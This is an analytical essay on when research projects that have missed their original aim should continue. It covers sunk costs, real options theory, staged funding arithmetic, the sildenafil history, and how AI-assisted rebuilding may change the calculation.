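Doody's own defence is about how we look to other people. You suffer what Doody calls "diachronic misfortune" if your choices over time lead to an outcome you like less than one you could have reached by choosing differently. Suppose you have paid $100 for an opera ticket and no longer feel like going. Staying at home would make it obvious that you would have done better to keep the $100, but you can hide this by going.

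This also explains why some sunk costs don't influence us. A camper who rents an expensive raincoat for a trip and sees no rain feels no urge to wear it, because wearing it in the sunshine wouldn't hide the misfortune. Doody argues that we have come to care about hiding our misfortunes because people want teammates who are predictable and tend to succeed, and that it can be reasonable to act on the desire to hide them.

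One could reply that the reason to go is then the desire to look good, not the money spent. Doody considers a version of this objection in which opera tickets explode if nobody uses them. You would have an excellent reason to go, but it would have nothing to do with honouring sunk costs. Doody's answer, which seems fair for opera tickets, is that the explosion is an accidental feature of the ticket, whereas having paid for the ticket is exactly what makes staying at home look like a failure.

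The larger problem for research is that continuing protects the researchers' reputation, while the funder and the public lose the better work that the team could have done. Other groups may also repeat the failed approach because nobody told them about it. Walton cites Senator Denton, who defended a public works programme on the grounds that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would be wasteful. Walton says that cancelling in such cases may be right on the costs and benefits and still be bad for the politician who does it. Doody concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make money. The same presumably applies to a funder whose main aim is good research.

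Doody's account also suggests why revised impact routes are attractive. Going to the opera works as a cover because it fits a story in which you wanted to go all along. A new route can provide similar cover for a team whose first one has failed, especially if the original aims were vague. Much of what a supporter of the start test hopes to catch is therefore behaviour that Doody finds reasonable in an individual.

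In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) also count reputation among the rational grounds for reacting to sunk costs. Reputation can matter for more than the researchers' vanity, since a laboratory that often drops its projects may struggle to find partners or volunteers for the next one. That harm could well amount to 1.5 units, but it is a future cost like any other. Reputation may also favour stopping, since some funders would rather back a laboratory known to stop when it should.

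#### Information and constraints

McAfee and colleagues give two further grounds, which are that past spending carries information and that it affects what people can still afford.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that if nobody knows how long a project will take, the time already spent can give some indication of when it will be done. That indication isn't always encouraging. Suppose a project is equally likely to take 6 or 20 researcher-years, so the expected total at the start is 13. If the team has used 7 and hasn't finished, the project must need 20, and 13 researcher-years still remain. But if such projects always take between 8 and 12, a team that has used 7 is probably close to the end.

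Past spending can also be evidence about value. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* argues that it reflects earlier estimates of what something was worth, and that the people who made those estimates may have known things we have since forgotten. This is a good reason to read the old files before cancelling a project. But the people who approved the project in the worked example were estimating the value of the first route, and their willingness to spend 7 researcher-years on it is very weak evidence about a fallback they hadn't thought of.

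In all these cases, the information belongs in the estimates of remaining cost and benefit. It may well change them by more than 1.5 and so reverse the verdict. Once the team has corrected its estimates, it mustn't also give the project extra credit for the money spent, because that would count the same evidence twice.

A team's limited alternatives can also justify continuing a project. Suppose the team has money for only 3 more researcher-years. It can't do the work that yields 2.5 units per researcher-year, because that work produces nothing until someone has put in 5. If its best feasible alternative yields 1 unit per researcher-year, finishing the fallback means giving up 3 units, not 7.5, and the project passes the continuation test after all. The earlier spending matters here because it used up money that could have paid for something better. But if the funder can give the 3 researcher-years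 to another group that already has the other 2, the better work is possible, and the funder should stop the project.

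## Whether starting a project includes the option to change its purpose

The continuation test doesn't settle what a funder was paying for at the start. If the funder was paying only for the first impact route, a revised route looks like an afterthought. But funders often expect research to lead somewhere they can't yet name, and they pay in stages so that they can respond to what turns up. On this view, the funder was paying from the start for the first route and the option to change to any of the possible later ones, so no later route has to justify the start on its own.

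### Paying for one stage at a time

The argument starts from a simpler option, the option to stop. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) model research as a series of stages. The funder pays for each stage as it comes, learns a little more about the final benefit, and receives that benefit only if every stage is completed. If the funder has to commit to the whole project at the outset, it should start only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. If it can review the project along the way, it can start some projects that fail this test, because it will pay for the later stages only if the earlier results are promising.

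The project in the worked example costs 10 researcher-years and has a 0.3 chance of yielding 40. If the funder commits to finishing it whatever happens, the plan is worth

0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2.

Now let the funder stop after 7 researcher-years, when the team learns whether the first route works. It pays the 7 in every case, but it pays the last 3 only when they will bring in 40, for a gain of 37. The plan is then worth

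−7 + 0.3 × 37 = 4.1.

The extra 2.1 comes from saving 3 researcher-years in the 70 per cent of cases where the first route fails.

With worse odds, a project may be worth starting only if it can be stopped after the first stage. If the first route had only a 0.2 chance of working, committing to finish would lose 2 on average, while the staged plan would gain 0.4.

A plan is also worth more if the team finds out earlier. If the team in the original example could find out after 2 researcher-years instead of 7, the plan would be worth −2 + 0.3 × 32 = 7.6. Roberts and Weitzman point out that a team that can choose the order of its stages should begin with those that provide the most information for their cost. In their example of oil exploration, a seismographic test is cheap compared with a rig. A company may be right to pay for the test even if drilling would lose money on average, because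 it will drill only where the test results are good.

Under some further assumptions, they derive an exact rule for when to continue. Let *μ* be the expected final benefit, *σ* the standard deviation of that benefit, and *C* the expected cost of finishing. Let *Y* be a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The funder should continue if

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*],

where the right-hand side is the average of *Y* over the cases in which it is at least *μ*. For a project that would cost 10 to finish, the rule gives these thresholds:

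| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | 0.0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

If there is no uncertainty, the ordinary rule applies and the benefit has to cover the cost. If there is a lot of uncertainty, the funder should continue even if finishing would do harm on average. That harm wouldn't happen, because the funder would stop before the end if the prospects stayed bad.

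Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the rule to the US government's decision on whether to subsidise making liquid fuel from coal, using data from 1980. They expected the fuel to cost about $44 a barrel when oil cost $30. They assumed that $10 billion would build three to five full-sized plants and settle most of the uncertainty that research could settle. On their main assumptions, the programme was worth starting if the fuel was expected to cost at most $11 a barrel more than oil in ten years' time. The gap at the time was $14, but a moderate rise in the price of oil would narrow it enough, so they favoured going ahead even though they thought the fuel would probably never be profitable.

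Weitzman and colleagues made their advice conditional on the government dropping the programme if the results were disastrous, or if its prospects merely stayed the same for some time. A project started as a long shot has to do better than expected to continue to each further stage. They argue that the possibility of stopping made the project worth starting, even though the money may look wasted in hindsight if it does stop early.

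None of this yet covers a change of purpose. In Roberts and Weitzman's model, the stages come in a fixed order and lead to one benefit. The derivation of the exact rule also assumes that beliefs change gradually and that the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. A team that suddenly discovers a second use for its heart drug doesn't fit these assumptions.

### Adding the openings nobody can name

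The same arithmetic extends to new purposes if we let a failed project sometimes turn into something else. In the worked example, there is a 0.5 chance that the first 7 researcher-years turn up the fallback, and finishing the fallback gains 3. The first route fails with a probability of 0.7, so the chance of a fallback adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.05, and the plan is worth

4.1 + 1.05 = 5.15.

(This leaves out the chance to finish the fallback as well when the first route works.)

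The planner can roughly estimate the value of that chance without knowing what the fallback will be. But almost all research sometimes turns up something unexpected, so the planner must also count this chance when valuing rival projects. The worked example does this if the normal yield of a researcher-year elsewhere already includes other teams' lucky finds.

The fallback matters most when the project is marginal. Suppose the first route has a 0.17 chance of working and everything else stays the same.

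| What the planner counts | Expected value of starting |
|---|---|
| The first route only | −0.7 |
| The chance of a fallback only | −5.5 |
| Both | +0.5 |

Neither reason is enough to start the project, but the two together are. Suppose the first route then fails and the team finds a fallback. That fallback alone would not have justified starting the project, but the project would not have been worth starting without the chance of finding one. The start test misses the value of that chance because it assesses the revised route on its own.

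This is a good argument against treating a failed start test as proof that the project was a mistake, but it doesn't make every later idea part of the original justification. In *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, a review of research on options in business, Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017) define an option as a right, without an obligation, to take some action later at a specified cost. They warn against using the word for mere possibilities. An investment creates an option when it gives a firm better access to an opportunity than others have, for example through a patent or knowledge gained by doing the work. The fallback qualifies because only this team already has the tools for it. If an outside group could do it just as cheaply, the team would have found an opportunity for others as well as itself, but would have no special claim to the funding.

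### Whether a flexible project can ever fail

All these calculations assume that the funder will stop the project when it should. In 2004, the *Academy of Management Review* published an exchange about whether organisations can do this once a project is free to change its aims.

Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option*, begin with the financial option, from which real options take their name. An investor pays a small sum for the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The investor can see the share's value in the market but can't influence it, and the right expires on a known date. If the share price is below the fixed price on that date, the investor loses only the small sum.

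A "real option" is an investment, such as a factory or a research programme, that works like a financial option. Some investments fit this comparison closely. For example, a firm with plants in two countries can watch wages and exchange rates and shift production when they move. Research fits less closely, because the team finds out what a technology is worth by working on it, and can change the technology or look for new customers as it goes. Adner and Levinthal describe this as moving from "wait and see" to "act and see".

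They argue that investing in stages is beneficial because the firm can abandon the project. Paying in instalments saves nothing if the firm always pays the next one. In open-ended research there is nearly always a case for doing so, because of what they call the "impossibility of proving failure". A failed trial shows that one version of the technology didn't work for one group of users, within one budget and by one date, but not that it would fail with more time or different users. They compare this with Karl Popper's point that tests can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. For projects the reverse is true, since one success proves that a project can succeed but no number of failures proves that it can't.

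A project may continue because of new directions that nobody foresaw at the start. Adner and Levinthal note that these directions played no part in the first justification but became "critical for the continuation" of the work. The more new directions a team can discover, the harder it is to say when the project should end. Most such projects also have no expiry date, which leaves the date of termination open to negotiation. It also tempts managers to overvalue the option, because an option looks more valuable on paper the longer it lasts.

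People inside an organisation will also disagree about when to stop. An executive with twenty projects is "holding the option" on each of them and can lose one without much harm. The manager of a single project is closer to "being the option". This manager knows the project's possibilities well but knows less about what else the organisation could do with the money, and may lose a job or a promotion if the project ends. The manager therefore worries most about ending a project that would have worked, while the executive also worries about projects that tie up people and money without producing anything. Adner and Levinthal spoke to managers at one technology firm where staff used the name "death row" for projects that the firm had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

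Their remedy is to decide at the outset which markets and technical approaches a project may try, and to set milestones and strict deadlines. They acknowledge that a team under such rules will sometimes have to leave a promising discovery unused because it lies outside the project's remit. They also doubt that a whole firm can bind itself, since it would have good reason to break its own rule when a real opportunity appeared. Managers can, however, hold a unit below them to a narrow task.

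Adner and Levinthal would want an organisation that seeks open-ended exploration to say so. It can set aside a modest budget for people to follow their curiosity, without pretending to have valued each idea as an option, and examine a project properly when researchers ask for substantial funding. That would suit much early research. It is less helpful when researchers have already spent heavily on a large project's first route and now want to explore.

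### The reply

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow accept that organisations find it hard to end projects and that managers at different levels see projects differently. But they think Adner and Levinthal leave out most of what makes options valuable. Besides abandoning a project, a firm has the flexibility to expand it, shrink it, delay it or put its results to another use.

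McGrath and colleagues draw on earlier work by Edward Bowman and Dileep Hurry, who wrote of "shadow options", opportunities that already exist in a firm's skills and equipment but that nobody has noticed. A firm has to recognise a shadow option before it can use it, and it often does so well after the investment that created the option. McGrath and colleagues treat this late recognition as central to the theory. Sildenafil's second use would be an example, since Pfizer had the compound and the trial volunteers before anyone recognised that use.

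They also object that fixed stopping rules don't account for what people learn during a project. A rule that managers write on the first day reflects what they believed then, and the work may show that some of those beliefs were wrong. One can make much the same complaint about the original-knowledge reading of the start test.

McGrath and colleagues imagine a mining company that sends a boat up an uncharted river to look for gold. The captain has a general direction and a rough time limit, but must choose a course at each bend. The gold turns out to be nearer the coast than expected, so the company builds a railway and a bridge instead of relying on boats. A strict plan based on the first map would have served the company badly.

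The story supports flexible methods better than flexible aims. The company wanted gold at the start and got gold at the end, so anyone could tell whether the voyage had succeeded. Adner and Levinthal's harder case is a captain who finds no gold and reports that the river would be excellent for fishing. His claim may be true and very valuable, but the company now needs a way to check it that doesn't depend on him.

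McGrath and colleagues respond by recommending better project management. They list practices that research has linked with ending or redirecting failing projects, such as replacing the project's leaders, publicly announcing a spending limit, evaluating the work regularly, and having someone other than the people who started a project judge it. They attribute famous failures such as the Iridium satellite phone venture to firms committing too much too early, rather than to thinking in terms of options.

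Their main real case is a team that McGrath advised at a large organisation in 2001. The team was planning a business around Bluetooth, then a new short-range wireless technology. It wanted to install expensive systems in public places, where people would use their devices to pay for things or get information about local shops. The plan depended on millions of people owning Bluetooth devices within three years, and on other companies making similar investments.

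The team divided the investment into stages and looked for cheap ways to test its assumptions. It planned to start in small markets where customers would pay for the existing technology to solve a specific problem, and to expand if that went well. In the end, the organisation closed the stand-alone venture and added the project to one of its existing business units. McGrath and colleagues say that this early change was easier because the team had spent and committed less.

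The case shows that a project can change its purpose and shrink at the same time, which Adner and Levinthal might have thought unlikely. But it is one case, told by someone who took part, and McGrath and colleagues don't report whether the Bluetooth work earned anything for the business unit. An outsider also stepped in because the team was making little progress, and a team left to review itself might have done worse.

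Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics were treating a strategic problem as merely one of implementation. An investment that gives access to a list of known follow-on projects is different from an experiment that leads people to discover new ones. If a firm makes it easy to abandon such experiments, it will lose some discoveries, however well it manages the process.

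In another commentary in the exchange, *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, Zardkoohi (2004) argues that organisations are likely to keep spending on failing projects mainly when they are regulated or do not seek profit. That worry applies to much research, because governments, universities and charities pay for so much of it. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) are more hopeful in their commentary, *Real options pricing and organizations*. They think that organisations suffer if they ignore investments of this kind, and so develop rules of thumb to counter their managers' biases. The start test could be one such rule, if its errors do less harm than the biases it corrects.

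### How often the fallback is real

The worked example can put a price on both sides' concerns. Suppose that whenever the first route fails, the team announces a fallback worth 6 and the funder pays for it, but the fallback is truly worth only 1. The funder spends 3 to gain 1, a loss of 2, in the 70 per cent of cases where the first route fails. The plan's value falls from 4.1 to

4.1 − 0.7 × 2 = 2.7.

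The project is still worth starting, but the funder has lost two thirds of the 2.1 that it gained by being able to stop. If the team announces a second fallback of the same kind and the funder pays again, the value falls to 1.3, which is worse than committing to the original plan from the beginning. After a third, the value is −0.1, so the project was not worth starting.

A project with a 0.2 chance of success is even more vulnerable. The staged plan was worth 0.4, but pursuing one worthless fallback after each failure turns that into a loss of 1.2. This illustrates Adner and Levinthal's warning that a funder can approve a project because it can stop later, then fail to stop, and lose money on a project it would otherwise have rejected.

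Real teams will sometimes be right that a fallback is worth funding. Suppose the team always announces a fallback after a failure, and some of these fallbacks are worth 6 while the rest are worth 1. The funder could stop every time, pay every time, or somehow pay only for the fallbacks worth 6.

| Share of fallbacks that are real | Stop every time | Pay every time | Pay only for the real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
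| 0% | 4.10 | 2.70 | 4.10 |
| 40% | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.94 |
| 50% | 4.10 | 4.45 | 5.15 |
| 100% | 4.10 | 6.20 | 6.20 |

Continuing every time is better than stopping every time if more than 40 per cent of the fallbacks are real. Continuing gains 3 when the fallback is real and loses 2 when it is false, so two real fallbacks offset three false ones. If a real fallback were worth only 4, continuing would gain 1, and more than two thirds of the fallbacks would have to be real.

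On the present-knowledge reading, every fallback in this example fails the start test because none is worth 10. A funder that applies the test this way gets the figures in the "stop every time" column. This policy is sensible if most fallbacks are excuses, but it gives up a lot of value if most are discoveries. McGrath and colleagues are aiming for the last column, where the funder can tell excuses from discoveries.

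A review that could identify which fallbacks are real would be quite valuable. When half of them are real, funding every fallback gains an average of 0.5 researcher-years after a failure, while funding only the real ones gains 1.5. The funder should therefore be willing to spend up to one researcher-year on a perfect review, a third of what the fallback would cost. Actual reviewers make mistakes, so their reviews are worth less. Reviews are worth very little if the reviewers get all their information from the team, because the team's estimate is what is in doubt.

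The disagreement therefore depends largely on what share of fallbacks are real, and neither side supplies that figure. Adner and Levinthal rely on conversations with managers and a general account of how organisations behave, and McGrath and colleagues rely on their one case. The share surely varies between fields and between teams. It is likely to be lower when a team has searched through many candidates for one that looks good enough, because of the selection discount. A funder could estimate the share among its own projects by recording what each revised route is expected to deliver and checking a few years later what it delivered.

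A funder without such records can still limit its losses by letting a project change its purpose once and then asking for results. In the example, one worthless fallback costs a lot less than three. But this rule will also stop a few teams just before they find something.

### When the search should never end

Stopping a team after repeated failures can be a mistake even when its purpose hasn't changed. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) describes a search that a rational researcher would never choose to abandon. Its introductory example is malaria. Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, but nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried it from person to person. Researchers could test soil, water or various animals, and some tests were much cheaper than others.

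In the model, a researcher faces a continuous range of possible approaches, at most one of which works. Each is equally likely to be the right one, but their costs differ and have no upper limit. In each period the researcher decides how many to try. Benkert and Letina prove that if the search is worth starting, it is never worth stopping until it succeeds. Since there may be no approach that works, the search may go on forever.

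A simplified version with ten approaches shows why. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the ten works, so each has a 5 per cent chance. The researcher tries the five cheapest and all fail. The chance that any approach works has fallen to 33 per cent, but the chance for each of the remaining five has risen to 6.7 per cent. If success is worth 100, the expected value of trying one of these has risen from 5 to 6.7, so an approach that costs 6 is now worth trying, although it wasn't at the start.

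In the full model, there is always another approach that costs only slightly more than the last one tried, so after each failure it is worth searching at least a little more. By contrast, economists more often model innovation as a researcher working on a single uncertain project, where each failure is evidence that the project won't succeed and eventually the researcher should give up.

Benkert and Letina conclude that outsiders should be careful about telling researchers to abandon a project. They criticise other economists' suggestion that teams set an "alarm clock" to end a search on time. Continuing after five failures may be a reasonable response to what the team has learned from them, even if it looks stubborn. An outside reviewer who considers only the falling chance of success leaves out what the team has learned.

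This is a useful caution for anyone applying either test from outside, but it depends on strong assumptions. The prize stays the same throughout, so the model covers a change of method but not a change of purpose. The failure of one approach also has to make the others more likely to succeed. In the worked example, the failure of the first route gives no information about whether the fallback is any good. If the approaches share an assumption that might be false, the failure of one can make the others less likely to succeed.

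The researcher in the model also searches less and less over time, approaching zero, because the remaining approaches are so expensive that fewer and fewer are worth trying. Most real projects can't shrink indefinitely, because they have to keep paying for a laboratory or a minimum number of staff. Eventually the little searching still worth doing would no longer cover these fixed costs, and the researcher should stop. Until then, the model supports continuing a small search, but it doesn't support keeping the full budget of a team that has failed for years.

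## When the test condemns a sound change of direction

A funder who wants to pay only for real fallbacks needs a way to tell them from excuses. The start test can do this for some projects but gets others badly wrong, because applying it means pretending the team lacks things it already has.

People who apply different tests to the same project may agree on all the facts. They differ on which ones to hold fixed.

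| Test | Knowledge | Assets | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start test, original-knowledge reading | What people knew at the start | None | Those open at the start |
| Start test, present-knowledge reading | What people know now | None | Those open now |
| Continuation test | What people know now | Everything the project has built | Those open now |

Only the last row describes a choice someone can make today. The start test is still a good guide when the factors it leaves out make little difference.

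### Four sound changes

Suppose a team has spent 9 researcher-years on a tool and needs 1 more to finish it. The tool turns out to be unsuitable for its original purpose, but it has a lesser use worth 4 researcher-years. This use fails the test on the present-knowledge reading, which assumes that none of the work has been done, because building the tool would take 10 researcher-years. It also fails on the original-knowledge reading, because even a planner who was certain of the lesser use wouldn't have spent 10 researcher-years on it. Yet finishing the tool gains 3, so both readings are wrong. If the team had spent only 5 researcher-years and needed 5 more, finishing would lose 1 and both readings would be right.

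In other projects, the early work leaves no tools but reveals something that nobody suspected. Suppose a team spends 7 researcher-years reaching such a finding, and 3 more would turn it into something worth 6 researcher-years. A newcomer who knew about the finding would also need only 3, so the remaining work passes both the continuation test and the present-knowledge reading. It wrongly fails only the original-knowledge reading, under which the new use must also justify the search that led to the finding.

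Doctors used minoxidil to treat high blood pressure and found that it made patients' hair grow, which led to a version for treating baldness. Annetine Gelijns and Alan Moskowitz describe this case in Pritchard's workshop proceedings, *Capturing the Unexpected Benefits of Medical Research* (2001). Nobody would have begun a blood-pressure programme in the hope of finding a hair treatment, but that was no reason to ignore the side effect once doctors had found it.

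Sometimes the world changes around a project that stays the same. Gelijns and Moskowitz recall that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first didn't want to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephones. Fibre optics then made the laser enormously useful for them. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and by 1991 fibre-optic cables could carry nearly 1.5 million.

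Suppose an outside change of this kind raises the value of a project's second use from 2 to 12 researcher-years, when the team has spent 7 and has 3 left. The new direction passes on the present-knowledge reading, since 12 is more than the total of 10. On the original-knowledge reading, a planner would have spent 7 for a chance to gain 9 (12 minus the remaining 3), and would have stopped there if the change never came. That is a good bet only if the change was at least 78 per cent likely, and few outside changes are so predictable. If the new use were worth only 8, it would fail on the present-knowledge reading too, but only because that reading leaves out the tools the team already has.

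A failed project can also leave a team with skills that reduce the work its next step requires. Suppose the next step is worth 5 researcher-years, and this team could do it in 3, while newcomers would need 6 because they'd have to learn the techniques first. Under the present-knowledge reading, we keep what people know and remove what they have built, and it isn't obvious whether a skill is something known or something built. If skills count as knowledge, the step takes 3 researcher-years and passes by 2. If newcomers have to acquire them, it takes 6 and fails by 1. Treating skills as something built seems more natural, because skilled people often can't write down what they know, but it gives the wrong answer. The original-knowledge reading is wrong under either treatment, because it also adds the work that taught the team its skills to the work the next step requires.

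Skills are an unreliable reason to continue, though, because people keep them when they leave a project. If the same skills would let this team produce 2 units per researcher-year on another project, taking the next step here would mean forgoing 6 units there, and the team should move.

### Sildenafil, stage by stage

The sildenafil project combined several of these changes. *Science, art and drug discovery*, a personal account of the research, dates the programme to 1985. *Sildenafil* (Ghofrani, Osterloh and Grimminger, 2006) reports that Pfizer formed the project team in 1986. The 2006 paper is partly an insider's history, because Osterloh ran clinical trials of the drug at Pfizer.

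The idea came from nitrates, the standard drugs for angina. Nitrates supply nitric oxide, which causes muscle cells in the walls of blood vessels to make cGMP, a messenger molecule that relaxes the muscle and so widens the vessel. But the body quickly gets used to nitrates, so Pfizer's scientists targeted a later step. They looked for a compound that would make the relaxation last longer by blocking PDE5, an enzyme that breaks down cGMP.

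Doctors already knew that drugs could produce erections. According to *Future perspectives for PDE5 inhibitors*, Giles Brindley injected himself with one just before going on stage at a urology meeting in 1983. But the treatments were injections into the penis, and Ghofrani and colleagues write that few researchers thought an effective pill was possible. No one had worked out the role of nitric oxide either. *Future perspectives for PDE5 inhibitors* credits three groups with doing so in 1991 and 1992, while *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors* gives the date as 1990.

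The trials then revealed two problems. Half of the drug left the bloodstream in about four hours, so angina patients would have had to take it at least three times a day. It also strengthened the effect of nitrates, which many of those patients would be taking, and this could make their blood pressure fall too low. In 1992, healthy volunteers took up to 75 milligrams three times a day for ten days, and some reported erections along with headaches, indigestion and muscle aches. The team thought little of the erections. In Cosmos' *How I discovered Viagra*, Osterloh remembers doubting that anyone would want a pill that took days to work.

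Accounts differ on how close Pfizer came to stopping. In Bloomberg's *The Little Blue Pill* (2017), the chemist David Brown says colleagues no longer came to the project's meetings, and senior managers harshly criticised him at a meeting in about June 1993. In *Rise of Viagra*, he recalls managers saying "You've wasted money for eight years" and adding that they would close the programme. Osterloh describes a calmer process, in which volunteers in further studies reported erections and the team decided to follow them up. Both men were looking back years later. If Brown remembers correctly, the managers were treating sunk cost as a reason to stop.

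The next study, a pilot, began in late 1993. Men with erectile dysfunction watched erotic videos while a device measured their erections. By mid-1994, the team had completed two such studies and found that higher doses had larger effects.

| Test, applied in late 1993 | What the decision-maker has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start test, original-knowledge reading | The reasoning of 1986 and no sign of a sexual effect | Fails |
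| Start test, present-knowledge reading | The volunteers' reports and the nitric oxide findings, but no compound | Probably passes |
| Continuation test | The same evidence and the compound | Passes easily for a pilot |

What was known when Pfizer changed direction might not have justified starting the project from scratch, though it seems sufficient now. The direct evidence came from healthy volunteers, and a newcomer would have had to find a compound as good as sildenafil before testing it on a single patient. Pfizer only needed to run the pilot, and could stop if the results were bad.

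The expensive decision came later, when Pfizer had to decide whether to pay for long-term trials with thousands of patients. In an earlier trial with more than 300 patients in Britain, Sweden and France, about 90 per cent had responded to the highest dose. Osterloh says the company had already spent "many millions" of dollars, that the long-term trials would cost hundreds of millions, and that the chance of getting a licence was still only one in five.

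Suppose that by this stage Pfizer had spent $50 million and had $200 million to go. With a one-in-five chance of success, the trials were worth paying for if a licensed drug would be worth more than $1 billion. A newcomer who also had to spend the first $50 million, and was sure of getting equally far, would have needed a drug worth more than $1.25 billion. (Both figures ignore the chance to stop partway through the trials.) The start test's threshold is therefore only a quarter higher here, while in the worked example it is more than three times as high. The choice between these two tests matters much less when most of the cost still lies ahead.

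There were serious doubts about going on. Gill Samuels of Pfizer, writing in the same proceedings as Gelijns and Moskowitz, says that after the pilots there were no agreed criteria for diagnosing erectile dysfunction, no good way to measure the drug's effects at home and no guidelines from regulators. In favor of going on, patients asked to stay on the drug, and no other company had a similar one. Pfizer went ahead, and by 1997 it had shown in 21 trials that sildenafil worked.

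A bet with a one-in-five chance of success may have been a bad one even if it succeeded, and people retell this story because it ended well. Samuels says such compounds are rare. Gelijns and Moskowitz found that secondary uses brought in 40 per cent of the revenue of the 20 best-selling drugs of 1993, but that sample also includes only successes. A funder can learn from the figure how much a second use can be worth, but not how often a struggling team will find one.

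Sildenafil later changed direction again. Butrous writes in *Early Development of Sildenafil for Pulmonary Hypertension* that Pfizer asked him in 1999 to look for further uses. He found studies by another company, May and Baker, suggesting that blocking PDE5 could lower blood pressure in the lungs of animals. That company had dropped its own compounds, but Pfizer had a drug already on sale, with safety data from thousands of people. The present-knowledge reading would ignore the existing drug and count the cost of developing one from nothing against the new use. The new use might still have passed, since other companies were developing treatments for the disease, but Pfizer had no reason to make its decision depend on whether it would.

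### A good aim and the wrong project

The start test can also approve a project that should stop. Suppose a team's first route fails and the team adopts a new aim worth 8. A project designed for that aim from scratch would cost 5, but adapting and finishing the existing project would cost 9.

Someone with nothing built would spend 5 to get 8, so the aim passes the present-knowledge reading by 3. It therefore justifies starting a new project, but not finishing the old one, which would lose 1.

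The mistake is easy to make because supporters usually describe a revised impact route in terms of its benefits. They show that the new aim is important and that someone ought to pursue it, which then seems to justify the existing project. A strict version of the start test would avoid this, because a project would pass only if someone would begin it *in its present design*. No one would, since the design costs at least 9 even before counting the work already done.

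The continuation test can also go wrong here if the team overlooks the fresh design, because "the best other use" of its resources includes a better way of doing the same thing. Suppose finishing the old project would use resources worth 6 instead of 9. Finishing would then gain 2 over the normal yield of the team's time, so a team that overlooked the fresh design would continue. But the fresh design would gain 3, so the team should scrap the old project and keep the aim.

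### When rebuilding gets cheap

In the worked example, the fallback fails under the present-knowledge reading because the tools would take 7 researcher-years to rebuild. If AI let someone redo that work in 1, a fresh start would take 1 + 3 = 4 researcher-years, and the fallback, worth 6, would pass by 2. The continuation test would still give +3, so the gap between the two tests would shrink from 7 to 1.

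| Researcher-years to redo the first 7 | Cost of a fresh start | Start test, present-knowledge reading | Continuation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | −4 | +3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | +3 |
| 1 | 4 | +2 | +3 |
| 0 | 3 | +3 | +3 |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence for the premise. It estimates how much of the company's research its AI agents can do unaided. In October 2026, they completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents succeeded at 43 per cent of tasks in building research infrastructure, and that testing an experimental tool now took a day instead of several.

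Those tasks are much shorter than 7 researcher-years. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives more direct evidence about rebuilding, because it tests whether AI models can recreate whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists in 14 hours for $251, and failed one of 2,001 checks. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, although Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of its results.

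Research projects contain more than code. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that AI cut the effort of redoing published computational work by a factor of four to six, counting the time people spent correcting the agent. The estimate is rough because it relies on the researchers' memory of similar work. That saving would reduce the 7 researcher-years to between 1.2 and 1.75, and the fallback would still pass the test.

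The savings are uneven, however. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), a study of methods for turning X-ray scans into images, an agent wrote every line of code. Adding and comparing 26 methods took only hours of human effort, but the code for the scanner's geometry needed many rounds of supervised correction. In *RECLAIM* (2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues asked agents to reproduce results from 100 recent machine-learning papers. Where the researchers had released no code, the best agent succeeded with only 15 per cent of papers. The four models they tested weren't the strongest available, so this probably understates what AI can do now.

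None of these sources discusses whether to continue a project, so the claim that AI could turn a failed start test into a pass is an inference from them. A sevenfold saving is plausible for some software but much less so for other work. AI can't rerun Pfizer's volunteer studies with computing time alone. Even for software, OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a report on eight projects, finds that checking the agents' work has become the bottleneck. It also warns that a rewrite doesn't carry over undocumented conventions or existing users' trust.

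The verdict changes only if rebuilding speeds up more than other work does. If AI made every kind of research seven times faster, a fresh start would take a seventh of the time, but each researcher-year would also yield seven times as much elsewhere, so the fallback would fail by the same margin as before. There is reason to expect rebuilding to speed up more than most research, because someone recreating a tool knows that it can exist and can often compare the copy with the original, while someone exploring a new question has no original to check against.

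Stopping is also safer when the tools are easy to rebuild. In the earlier example of a fallback equally likely to be worth 5 or 0, keeping the tools in working order took 0.4 researcher-years and gave an average net gain of 0.6. Suppose a team that had deleted the tools could rebuild them in 1 researcher-year. If the fallback turned out to be worth 5, the team would spend 4 in total to get it, for an average net gain of 0.5 across both outcomes. Keeping the tools would be only slightly better, and if upkeep required more than 0.5, the team should delete them and move on.

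### When the test is right

Suppose a team's treatment has failed, and the team now justifies continuing the same experiments by saying that the project trains young scientists. Anyone could have named this benefit at the start, and nothing the team has learned since makes it more valuable. The project would also be an odd way to provide training. If 3 more researcher-years on the old experiments would give training worth 4 units, and a proper training programme would give 7 units for the same effort, continuing would lose 3 units of training value.

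In this case, the start test correctly condemns the project because the new reason was available from the beginning, a more direct project would serve it better, and the planned work hasn't changed.

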